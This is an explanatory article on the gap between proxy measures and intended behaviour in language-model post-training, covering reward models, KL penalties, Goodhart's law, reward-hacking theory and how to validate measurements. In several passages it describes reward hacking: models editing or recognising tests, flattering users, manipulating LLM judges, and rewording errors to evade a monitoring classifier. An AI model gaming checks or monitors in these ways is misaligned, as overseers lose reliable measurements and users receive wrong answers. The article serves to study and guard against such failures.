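# Managing the gap between proxy measures and intended behavior in AI model development

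## Proxies, targets and how language models are trained

A proxy measure is a quantity people measure in place of something they care about but cannot measure directly or cheaply. Developers of language models, the programs behind chat assistants and coding agents, rely on such measures throughout their work. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), that objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore put the model through a second phase, post-training, to bring its behavior closer to what they intend. Post-training requires far more judgments about which response is better than any group of experts could make carefully, so developers use ratings, automatic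 tests and scores from other models. Optimizing these proxies can raise their values while the intended behavior stays the same or gets worse.

### One assistant, three proxies

Suppose a company builds an assistant that should give correct and useful medical information. That behavior is the **target**, the behavior the developers intend. They usually cannot measure it directly or easily. A physician might need half an hour to check one answer, and whether the answer was useful depends on what the user did next, which the company seldom learns. The company therefore uses a **proxy**, a quantity it can measure instead, to train the model, choose between versions or decide on release.

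Users can only rate what they are able to judge, so someone who receives a warm but mistaken reassurance about chest pain may give it five stars. A **reward model** is a second model that learns from people's preferences between responses and gives any new response a numerical score. It imitates the judgments of labelers who had a few minutes per answer and no patient to examine. A refusal test uses a fixed set of harmful and acceptable requests to measure two rates. The **violation rate** is the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe answer, and the **false refusal rate** is the share of acceptable requests that the model declines. Developers need both, because a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero. For example, a model that reacts to the word "dangerous" will refuse a parent who has good reason to ask how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. *Reinforcement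 Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, describes a 2023 case in which a chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. Both rates measure only whether the model answers safely or declines, so a useless answer to an acceptable question counts as a success.

The **proxy-target gap** is the difference between the proxy score and how well the model meets the target. Outside an experiment, nobody can compute the gap exactly, because there is no direct measure of the target. In experiments, researchers choose a scoring function, called a **gold reward**, to stand in for the target and hide it from training.

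### Post-training, step by step

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) described an early version of the method for language models. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train GPT-3 to follow instructions in general.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write examples of the behavior they want, and the model trains to reproduce them. For the medical assistant, clinicians would write example answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. The result is a **policy**, the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability, π(*y*|*x*), to each possible response *y* to a prompt *x*.

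Next come preference comparisons. The model produces several responses to one prompt and a labeler picks the best or ranks them. Ziegler and colleagues had labelers choose among four, partly because people found it hard to give consistent absolute scores. The reward model then trains to predict these choices. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is its score, it treats the probability that a labeler picks response *b* from the set as

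exp *r*(*x*, *y*_b) / Σ_i exp *r*(*x*, *y*_i)

and training adjusts the scores so that the choices people really made become as probable as possible. With two responses, a lead of one point means a predicted 73% chance of being the favorite, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only differences count, so the score has no natural zero: adding the same amount to every score would leave all the predictions as they were. A high score therefore means that labelers like these would probably choose this answer over others. It carries information about medical correctness only so far as the labelers could recognize it.

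In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. One complete response or task attempt is a **rollout**, and a copy of the model saved during training is a **checkpoint**. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million rollouts in a training run, using reward models trained on 5,000 human comparisons in some tasks and 60,000 in others, so the reward models scored almost all the responses without a person looking at them.

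For this reason the objective contains a brake. Training maximizes

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π, ρ)

where E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's responses, ρ is the **reference policy** (the model as it stood before this optimization), and β sets the strength of the brake. **KL divergence** measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. One takes the responses that the policy now gives, asks how many times more probable each has become than it was under the reference policy, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. Identical policies have a KL divergence of zero. If the reference policy split evenly between two answers and the trained policy splits 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). In practice the algorithm charges the penalty response by response, and replaces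 *r*(*x*, *y*) with *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y*|*x*)/ρ(*y*|*x*)].

Ziegler and colleagues measured the distance from a model that had not yet seen any preference data. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates a version that measures it from the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty preserves some variety in the responses and keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. In the 2019 work on writing style, the penalty also covered part of the intended behavior. The labelers judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

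The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward model. The policy that maximizes the objective gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β), where ρ is the reference policy, *r* is the reward model's score and β is the weight of the penalty. If the reference policy is evenly split between a blunt, correct answer and a friendly one with a dosing error, and the reward model scores the friendly one a point higher, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when β is 0.1. Raising β moves this figure closer to 50% but never below it.

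Developers can also optimize for a proxy without changing the model. In **best-of-n**, they draw *n* responses from the same policy, score them and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Setting *n* to 1 gives the original policy, and increasing *n* optimizes more strongly for the proxy. A response with probability *p* on each draw is selected with probability at most *n* times *p*, so the KL divergence from the original policy cannot exceed log *n*, or about 2.8 nats for 16 draws. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and, as Lambert notes, usually moves the policy much further from the original.

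The reward can also come from proxies other than a reward model. A **verifiable reward** comes from an automatic check, such as unit tests for code or a known answer to a mathematics problem. The medical assistant could train on dose calculations whose results are on file. Such a check doesn't depend on the labelers' tastes, but it works only for tasks with a checkable result. It also checks only the result, so a program written to recognize the particular test cases would pass. An **LLM judge** is a language model that developers prompt to grade another model's output, often against a written list of criteria ("does the answer mention the interaction with blood thinners?"). It can grade open-ended answers that unit tests can't, and developers can rewrite its criteria quickly, but its grades depend on its accuracy on medical questions and its bias toward certain styles.

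**Overoptimization** means optimizing a proxy past the point where the target stops improving. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model may score well on new prompts too, because it has become better at earning the score, but the higher score no longer reflects improvement on the target. **Reward hacking** means earning a high reward through a flaw in the reward or the environment, without doing the intended task. A coding model that edits the tests is a clear example. Flattery that labelers or users reward is a less obvious one, and a GPT-4o update became notorious for it in April 2025.

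### Goodhart's law and the surrogate endpoint

The general idea is older than language models. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by the money supply in order to control inflation, and each tended to choose whichever measure of money had, up to then, shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year the British economist Charles Goodhart said of "any observed statistical regularity" that it "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The popular form comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes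 a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the number that people try to raise, so in the vocabulary of language models it is the proxy.)

The 1975 wording is more careful and more useful here, because it describes a tendency and concerns a relationship observed under one set of conditions. Developers who find that reward-model scores agree with physicians' grades have observed that agreement only in their present model's responses. Training on the score then produces different responses, and the earlier agreement is no evidence about those. The law does not specify how soon the relationship fails or which of several forms the failure takes.

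Medicine has long experience with this problem. The *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, quotes the legal definition of a **surrogate endpoint** as a marker, such as a laboratory measurement or physical sign, that is "not itself a direct measurement of clinical benefit". Investigators use one when it would take too long to observe whether patients feel better or live longer. For example, the FDA accepts lower blood pressure as evidence of benefit because enough trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Of the new drugs the agency approved between 2010 and 2012, 45 percent were approved on the basis of a surrogate. If a surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, the FDA can grant accelerated approval, and the manufacturer must then confirm the benefit in trials after the drug is on sale.

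A surrogate is valid only if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger condition than correlation with the outcome. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* recounts the classic failure, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s and early 1990s, in which the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended but deaths from arrhythmia rose. According to the FDA, even a validated surrogate can mislead in a new setting, usually because the treatment has other effects that the surrogate does not measure. A training run is a treatment in this sense, because it changes many things about a model besides the score. It also tests a surrogate more harshly than most drugs do, because a policy changes in response to every batch of scores, while a drug's chemistry does not change in response to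 each blood-pressure reading.

### Five jobs for a measurement

The optimization pressure on a measurement depends on how developers use it. The same refusal test or LLM judge can serve any of five roles.

| Job | What developers do with the number | Example for the medical assistant | How pressure reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Let an algorithm adjust the model to raise it | Reward-model score | Through every update |
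| Checkpoint selection | Keep the saved copy with the best value | Refusal test on 20 checkpoints | Through the choice among copies, a mild form of best-of-n |
| Held-out check | Compare it with the training signal | Physicians' grades on a sample of answers | Only when people revise the training because of it |
| Release gate | Ship the model only if it passes a threshold | Upper limits on both refusal-test rates | Through repeated attempts to pass |
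| Deployment monitor | Watch it during real use | Classifier that flags dangerous dosing advice | Only when flagged conversations feed back into training |

A measurement in the third role is a **held-out signal**, which developers keep out of training and use only to check the result. A **monitor** is a classifier or LLM judge that reads transcripts from training or deployment and flags unwanted behavior.

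Moving a measurement up this table, from monitoring to training, can make it useless as a monitor. Developers may be tempted to do it anyway, because a number good enough to reveal a problem looks good enough to train the problem away. Suppose the assistant makes 100 dosing errors in 10,000 answers, and the classifier that flags dosing advice catches 80 of them. The developers then penalize flagged answers during training, and the flags fall to zero. If training removed exactly the errors that the classifier could detect, 20 remain and the classifier catches none of them. The assistant has improved, but the classifier's detection rate has fallen from 80% to zero. The result could also be worse, because rewording an error so that the classifier misses it lowers the penalty as much as correcting it does. The developers cannot tell these cases apart from the flag count alone. Training on the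 classifier may still have been a sensible choice, but they now need another measurement to monitor dosing errors.

A team that consults its held-out check after each run and changes the recipe until the check improves is slowly selecting on it. The effect is similar to training on the check directly, but smaller. Ziegler and colleagues openly reused check data for training. They collected fresh human comparisons to see how often the current policy beat the original, then added those labels to the reward model's training data. Each label served once as a check before it was used for training, and the next check used new labels.

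A held-out measurement can still share errors with the training signal. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate their model with the same pool of labelers whose choices had trained it. Approval from those labelers shows that the model has learned to satisfy them, but it may have done so by exploiting quirks in how they work, since training rewards that. Ouyang and colleagues therefore tested their model on prompts from customers who were absent from the training data and, in a preliminary experiment, also collected judgments from labelers who had produced none of that data. New prompts can show whether the model handles unfamiliar questions, but detecting an error that all the original labelers shared, such as mistaking a confident tone for medical knowledge, requires labelers who don't make it.

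## What theory says about optimizing an imperfect measure

The correlation coefficient *r* is the common measure of how well a proxy agrees with its target. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Two hypothetical proxies show how little we can predict from *r* about what happens when someone optimizes a proxy.

### Two proxies under best-of-n

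Suppose the first proxy equals the target plus an independent error, and that target and error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy then has variance 2, and its correlation with the target is 1/√2, or 0.71. If we draw 100 responses and keep the one with the highest proxy score, that score averages about 3.55, because the largest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the proxy's standard deviation is √2. The chosen response's target value averages about 1.77, half its proxy score, because target and error contribute equally to the variation in the score. The average target value keeps rising with more draws, reaching 2.29 for best-of-1000.

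The second proxy looks far better, with a correlation of 0.97 with the target. It equals the target exactly for 999 responses in 1,000, and the target again follows the standard normal distribution. The remaining response is degenerate, perhaps a page of soothing phrases with no medical content, and has a target value of −3 and a proxy score of +5. Best-of-100 gives an average target value of 1.98, a little more than the first proxy achieved. But a batch of 1,000 contains a degenerate response 63% of the time, and that response almost always has the highest proxy score, so best-of-1000 lowers the average target value to −0.7, which is worse than no selection at all. A policy that maximized this proxy would produce only degenerate responses.

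The correlation between a proxy and the intended behavior is an average over the model's current responses, weighted by how often the model gives each one. Optimization changes those weights, so a response too rare to affect the correlation can come to dominate the model's output. Such a response may also be too rare to find by sampling. If one response in 1,000 were degenerate and the proxy tracked the intended behavior perfectly on the rest, a developer who checked 500 responses would have a 61% chance of seeing no degenerate ones and would then report a perfect correlation.

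### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail under optimization, and left open whether there are more. The first of the two invented proxies shows **regressional Goodhart**. The proxy differs from the target by some error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. When a reward model is trained on hasty labels, for example, the best-scoring of 100 medical answers owes part of its score to noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction, which in the example is to expect half the apparent gain. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change which response is chosen, because discounting every score equally leaves the same one on top.

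In **extremal Goodhart**, optimization pushes into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds, as with the second proxy. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), strong optimization moves a language model toward kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. *Embedded Agency* considers this form harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be abrupt.

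**Causal Goodhart** occurs when a proxy and its target are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the target. It does not require extreme values. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no more informative. If length and information always occur together in ordinary answers, developers cannot detect the mistake from those answers alone and have to test whether padding an answer raises its score.

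**Adversarial Goodhart** occurs when an agent games the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left it out because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their own evaluation, and warned that the regularities it measured might fail once models could do so. The survey by Wang and colleagues now lists models manipulating LLM judges and coding agents rewriting tests among the typical patterns of reward hacking.

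A flaw can belong to more than one category. Padding is a causal failure at ordinary lengths and may become an extremal one when answers grow longer than any the labelers read. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that how much these flaws matter depends on the amount of optimization. The 0.97 proxy would work quite well for choosing among 20 responses but very badly as the reward in a training run of two million rollouts.

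### Averaging several proxies

If one proxy contains too much error, an obvious remedy is to average several. Suppose there are *k* of them, each equal to the target plus an error of variance 1, and that any two errors have correlation *c*. The error in the average then has variance (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)/*k*, and the correlation between the average and the target is

*r* = 1 / √(1 + (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)/*k*)

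| Proxies averaged | Correlation between errors | *r* with the target | Target gain from best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.71 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 1.92 |
| No limit | 0.6 | 0.79 | 1.98 |

As *k* grows, the error variance falls toward *c*, so *r* can never exceed 1/√(1 + *c*). When errors are correlated at 0.6, that ceiling is 0.79, and two proxies with independent errors do better than any number of proxies with errors this correlated. Four reward models trained on the same labelers' choices are likely to share the labelers' bias toward a confident tone. Adding a fifth would average out a little more noise but would not reduce that bias.

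Developers should therefore look for signals whose errors have different causes, even if those signals are somewhat less accurate. The single proxy in the earlier example has an *r* of 0.71. Adding an equally good proxy whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.6 raises *r* to 0.75. Adding instead a much weaker proxy, with twice the error variance and an *r* of only 0.58, raises it to 0.76 if its errors are independent. For the medical assistant, a crude automatic check of doses may help more than another polished reward model.

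The same reasoning applies to rare exploits. An ensemble of reward models protects against an exploit only to the extent that its members disagree about it. If a second proxy also gives the degenerate response +5, the average is still +5. If the second proxy correctly scores it at −3, the average is 1, which will hardly ever win against 999 ordinary responses.

### Almost every proxy is hackable

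In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe under any amount of optimization. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Their main theorem concerns policies that choose actions probabilistically, as language models do. If all such policies are allowed, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only when it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, but it assumes nothing about the size or distribution of the proxy's error.

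The condition is much stronger than ranking all responses correctly. Suppose three answers to a prompt have target values of 10, 6 and 0, and the proxy gives them 10, 4 and 0, which preserves their order. A policy that always gives the middle answer scores 6 on the target and 4 on the proxy, while a policy that gives the best and worst answers equally often averages 5 on both. The second policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the target, so the proxy is hackable. Because average reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers, a proxy ranks every mixture of answers as the target does only if its values have the right spacing as well as the right order.

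Skalse and colleagues show that it doesn't help to consider only policies that already do well, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies does help, because as long as at least two of them behave differently, some useful unhackable proxy exists that doesn't simply copy the true ranking. They give the example of a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms. A developer choosing among 20 checkpoints is also working from a finite list, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the developer's reward model is one of the safe proxies.

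For someone who doesn't know the error distribution, the result is weak because it treats nearly all proxies alike. A proxy that is slightly wrong and one that rewards nonsense both count as hackable. In the three-answer example, fully optimizing the proxy would even produce a good outcome, since the proxy and target agree on the best answer. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy itself before deployment.

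### A guarantee based on correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a less strict standard. They define a proxy as any reward that correlates positively with the true reward under a reference policy, and they say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when cars drive the way people do. The optimized policy had autonomous cars block the highway on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

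Their theorem gives a lower bound on the true reward. Let Δ*T* be the rise in the average target and Δ*P* the rise in the average proxy, each in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

Δ*T* ≥ (1/*r*) · [Δ*P* − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²)]

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. Like the KL divergence, it is an average over the responses the policy now gives, but of the probability ratio minus 1 instead of the ratio's logarithm.

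To prove the bound, let *P* and *T* be the proxy and target, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The part of the proxy that the target doesn't account for is *e* = *P* − *rT*, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − *r*². When the policy moves from reference probabilities ρ to new probabilities π, the average of *e* changes by Σ *e*(π − ρ). Each term of this sum is the product of √ρ · *e* and (π − ρ)/√ρ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of products cannot exceed the product of the two root sums of squares, which here are √(1 − *r*²) and √χ². So *e* can account for at most √((1 − *r*²)χ²) of the rise in the proxy. The rest must come from *r* · Δ*T*, and dividing by *r* gives the bound.

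The guarantee is conservative because it has to cover every error distribution with a given correlation, including very unfavorable ones. For best-of-n on a continuous score, χ² equals (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1). With the first invented proxy, where *r* is 0.71, the bound guarantees a target gain of at least 0.32 for best-of-4, and the actual gain is 0.73. Beyond best-of-12, it no longer guarantees any gain. For best-of-100, it rules out only a loss of more than 3.5 standard deviations, although the target actually rises by 1.77.

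Laidlaw and colleagues suggest penalizing a policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy instead of its KL divergence. A response that has become 1,000 times more probable adds log 1,000, or 6.9, to the average that makes up the KL divergence, but 999 to the one that makes up χ², so a χ² penalty discourages rare exploits far more strongly. They tested both penalties on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37 on the larger model, and optimization without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL setting raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² setting to 16.94 (medians of five runs), a small difference given that the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. The larger model was also an imperfect measure, and they did not train on it directly because they found that enough optimization could hack it too.

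For tasks with many steps, they would also measure the distance over the situations a policy reaches, as well as over its choices in each one. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses at each step took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The two distances are the same for a single chat response, but they can differ for an agent that uses tools.

To apply the bound, a practitioner must know *r* under the reference policy, including its rare responses. The developer who checked 500 responses and missed the degenerate one would enter *r* = 1. The penalty term would then be zero, and the formula would imply that the whole rise in the proxy was real. Even with a correct *r*, the bound may not be useful, since Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

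### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether the KL penalty can protect against errors in a reward model depends on how likely very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. Financial returns are a familiar example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

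The construction makes very high scores slightly less rare. Suppose a response's chance of scoring above *t* is 1/*t*³. A policy that gives responses scoring above 100 a total probability of 5%, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 5 points with a KL divergence of 0.49 nats from the original policy. It could achieve the same minimum gain by giving a probability of 0.5% to responses scoring above 1,000, with a divergence of 0.07 nats, or 0.0005% to those scoring above a million, with a divergence of about 0.00014 nats. If the score were normally distributed with variance 1, a 5-point rise would require at least 12.5 nats. When the heavy tail comes from the error and the target itself is light-tailed, any gain in the average target value disappears as the KL divergence approaches zero. The proxy reward still rises without limit, while the model behaves as it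 did before except for a very rare absurd response.

Kwa and colleagues show that when the error is light-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises the target without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) draws a similar distinction between types of error. Normal errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect, while power-law errors with a thicker tail than the target's produce a strong one, in which higher scores among the top responses are associated with lower target values.

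Even light-tailed errors can make a proxy fail if they are not independent of the target. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is unbiased at every level of the target but makes errors only on middling responses. The target is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the target lies between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. A very high score is then far more likely to come from a middling response with a large error than from an excellent one. As the score cutoff rises, the average target value of the selected responses goes back to 0. A reward model that judges excellent and terrible answers well but sometimes greatly overrates mediocre ones would have this defect.

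To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. One scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the other scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on the random strings. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would require about 13 nats and add less than 0.03 points to the average reward. Yet in experiments, optimizing against reward models does reduce the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors and the target depend on each other.

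A sample can't show the shape of the tail beyond its own largest values. An error that occurs once in a million responses will probably be missing from a sample of 16,000 texts but appear in a long training run. The theorem shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, and whether training finds one depends on the algorithm. A bounded reward, such as pass or fail on a set of tests, rules out arbitrarily high scores, though other exploits remain. Clipping a reward can remove information when extreme outcomes matter, as they do in stock trading.

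### When to stop

If the target first rises and then falls as the proxy is optimized, a developer could stop at the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the reversal geometrically and derives a stopping rule from it. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the target's is less than 90 degrees, moving along the proxy's direction at first raises both. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can only move along it, and the movement that still raises the proxy may lower the target.

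A policy with three possible answers illustrates this. The evasive answer is worth 0 on both measures, the accurate one is worth 2 on the target and 1 on the proxy, and the reassuring one is worth 1 on the target and 2 on the proxy. The policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time, so its average target value is 1. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to replace evasive answers with reassuring ones, which also raises the average target value to 1.33. Once no evasive answers are left, the policy can raise the proxy further only by replacing accurate answers with reassuring ones, which eventually lowers the average target value back to 1.

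The rule is to stop optimizing when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times what it would be if nothing blocked the proxy's direction, where θ is the largest angle the developer believes could separate the proxy from the target. In the example, the true angle is 60 degrees, and setting θ to that value gives a threshold of 0.87. The relative gain is 1 on the first stretch and 0.5 on the second, so optimization stops at the corner, where the target is highest. A developer who set θ to 20 degrees would continue to the end, because 0.5 is still above the resulting threshold of 0.34.

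Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly drawn rewards. Ordinary optimization eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of the experiments, and the rule prevented every such drop. But because the rule stops optimization as soon as going further might reduce performance on any target within the permitted angle, it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment.

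If the real angle θ is larger than the assumed one, the rule may in the worst case protect no better than unrestrained optimization. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments where available. But θ depends on all possible actions, even those the current policy rarely takes. For a language model, these actions include countless strings that no expert will grade.

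## Testing whether a measurement predicts the intended behavior

Developers cannot grade every response a model might give, but they can carefully grade a sample from each of their existing models and check whether a measurement that takes less work ranks the models in the same order. This correlational study requires no new training. Each data point is a whole model or checkpoint, whereas the correlations in the theory above were across the responses of a single model.

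### A procedure for choosing a measurement

Suppose the developers of the medical assistant want a cheap substitute for physicians' grades and are considering an LLM judge, an automatic dose check and a refusal test. They could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the target in words that a grader can apply, such as "the answer contains nothing a physician would correct for safety". Developers who do this after seeing the candidates' scores may end up defining the target as whatever the tests cover.
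2. Collect past checkpoints from several training runs and model families, including some that turned out badly. Twenty checkpoints from one run resemble each other and carry much less information than 20 from separate runs.
3. Obtain the costly measurement for every checkpoint. At half an hour per answer, grading 100 answers from each of 24 checkpoints takes physicians 1,200 hours, so these studies tend to be small.
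4. Compute the rank correlation between each candidate and the physicians' grades. If *d* is the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks and there are *n* checkpoints without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). Ranks suit the purpose because developers mostly need to know which checkpoint is better, and one extreme score cannot dominate the result.
5. Leave one model family out, choose the best candidate using the others, and see how well it ranks the checkpoints in the family left out.
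6. Repeat the calculation with only those checkpoints whose scores fall in the range expected during the coming run.
7. Remove the part of the correlation that general capability explains.

A high correlation over all the checkpoints can come entirely from differences that don't matter for the next decision. Suppose there are three checkpoints from each of three generations of the assistant. Physicians and the LLM judge both rank every newer generation's checkpoints above every older one's, but within each generation the judge reverses the physicians' order. The rank correlation is 0.80 over all nine checkpoints and −1 within each generation. A developer who used this judge to choose among the checkpoints of the next run would pick the worst one. Holding out one generation and comparing the rankings of its checkpoints alone reveals the problem.

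Restricting the range of models lowers the correlation even when the judge makes no such systematic mistake. If a measurement correlates with the target at 0.87 over a wide range of models, and the models in the coming run vary only 30% as much in their scores, the expected correlation among them is about 0.47, assuming a linear relationship with the same scatter everywhere. The correlation falls because the measurement's errors, though no larger than before, are now large compared with the differences it has to detect.

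General capability is a problem because larger and better-trained models improve on almost everything together. Let *r*_xy be the correlation between the candidate and the target, and let *r*_xz and *r*_yz be their correlations with a general capability score. The partial correlation, which is what remains after removing capability, is

(*r*_xy − *r*_xz · *r*_yz) / √((1 − *r*_xz²)(1 − *r*_yz²))

Suppose a refusal test correlates at 0.70 with the physicians' grades, and the grades correlate at 0.80 with capability. If the test correlates with capability at 0.85, the partial correlation between the test and the grades, controlling for capability, is only 0.06, and the developers would learn almost as much from a general knowledge test they already run. If the test correlates with capability at 0.30, the partial correlation is 0.80. A low partial correlation means that the test adds little to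 the capability score, though the test may still be useful because good medical advice depends on capability.

### How little ten models can show

The usual way to compute a 95% confidence interval for a correlation *r* across *n* models is to transform *r* to *z* = ½ log((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and transform both ends back. The standard error of *z* is about 1/√(*n* − 3). For *r* = 0.7 over 10 models, the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.92, so the measurement could be nearly useless or excellent. With 30 models, the interval narrows to between 0.45 and 0.85. These figures assume independent models, so the interval should be wider if the set contains several checkpoints from one run.

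Measurement error also lowers the observed correlation. If noise accounts for 30% of the variation in the judge's scores and 20% of the variation in the physicians' grades, a true correlation of 0.9 will appear as about 0.67. Grading more answers per checkpoint reduces this problem, but it leaves physicians less time to grade more checkpoints.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Researchers have studied reward models in this way because choosing a poor one can waste a whole training run. A typical reward-model benchmark presents a prompt with good and bad responses and counts how often the reward model scores the good one higher. The measurement that takes more compute is the quality of the responses developers get when they use the reward model for best-of-n or training.

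How the benchmark's responses were chosen makes a large difference. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 reward models on mathematics, where the target is a correct answer, and compared 16 benchmark designs. They also measured each reward model's overoptimization as the area between its proxy-score and true-score curves under best-of-n, divided by the area under the true-score curve, using 1,024 answers per problem. This took over 500,000 model evaluations per reward model, so a benchmark that predicted the result would save a lot of computation.

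One design followed the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, by pairing correct solutions written by people with wrong ones from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. With one of the study's two policies, scores on this design had an *r*² of 0.03 with the overoptimization number, so they explained 3% of its variation among the reward models. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and tended to skip steps, while the wrong ones were longer, so a reward model could score well by preferring short answers. The *r*² rose to 0.82 when the benchmark instead compared a correct solution rewritten by GPT-4o with a wrong answer from a randomly chosen model, and to 0.94 with three correct and three wrong answers, all from randomly chosen models. Variety in the wrong answers mattered more than their number, as three wrong answers from different models gave 0.92, compared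 with 0.21 for three stylistic versions of one wrong answer.

The benchmark design that most closely tracked overoptimization was not the best predictor of training results. A design with an *r*² near 0.9 for overoptimization had an *r*² of 0.74 for the results of PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm), while the best design for predicting PPO results exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark solely to match measured overoptimization. Their explanation is plausible, because the strictest scoring method, which requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one, resembles best-of-n sampling more than training. But with 14 reward models, the 95% interval for an *r*² of 0.74 runs from 0.37 to 0.91, so the difference may be due to chance.

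In a larger study, *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also found that benchmarks predict how well reward models perform in best-of-n selection better than how well they perform in training. They built a benchmark mostly from unpublished questions that people had put to chat models, and checked that none overlapped with 20 common language model tests. In most categories, each item has one correct response and three incorrect ones. They then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on those tests.

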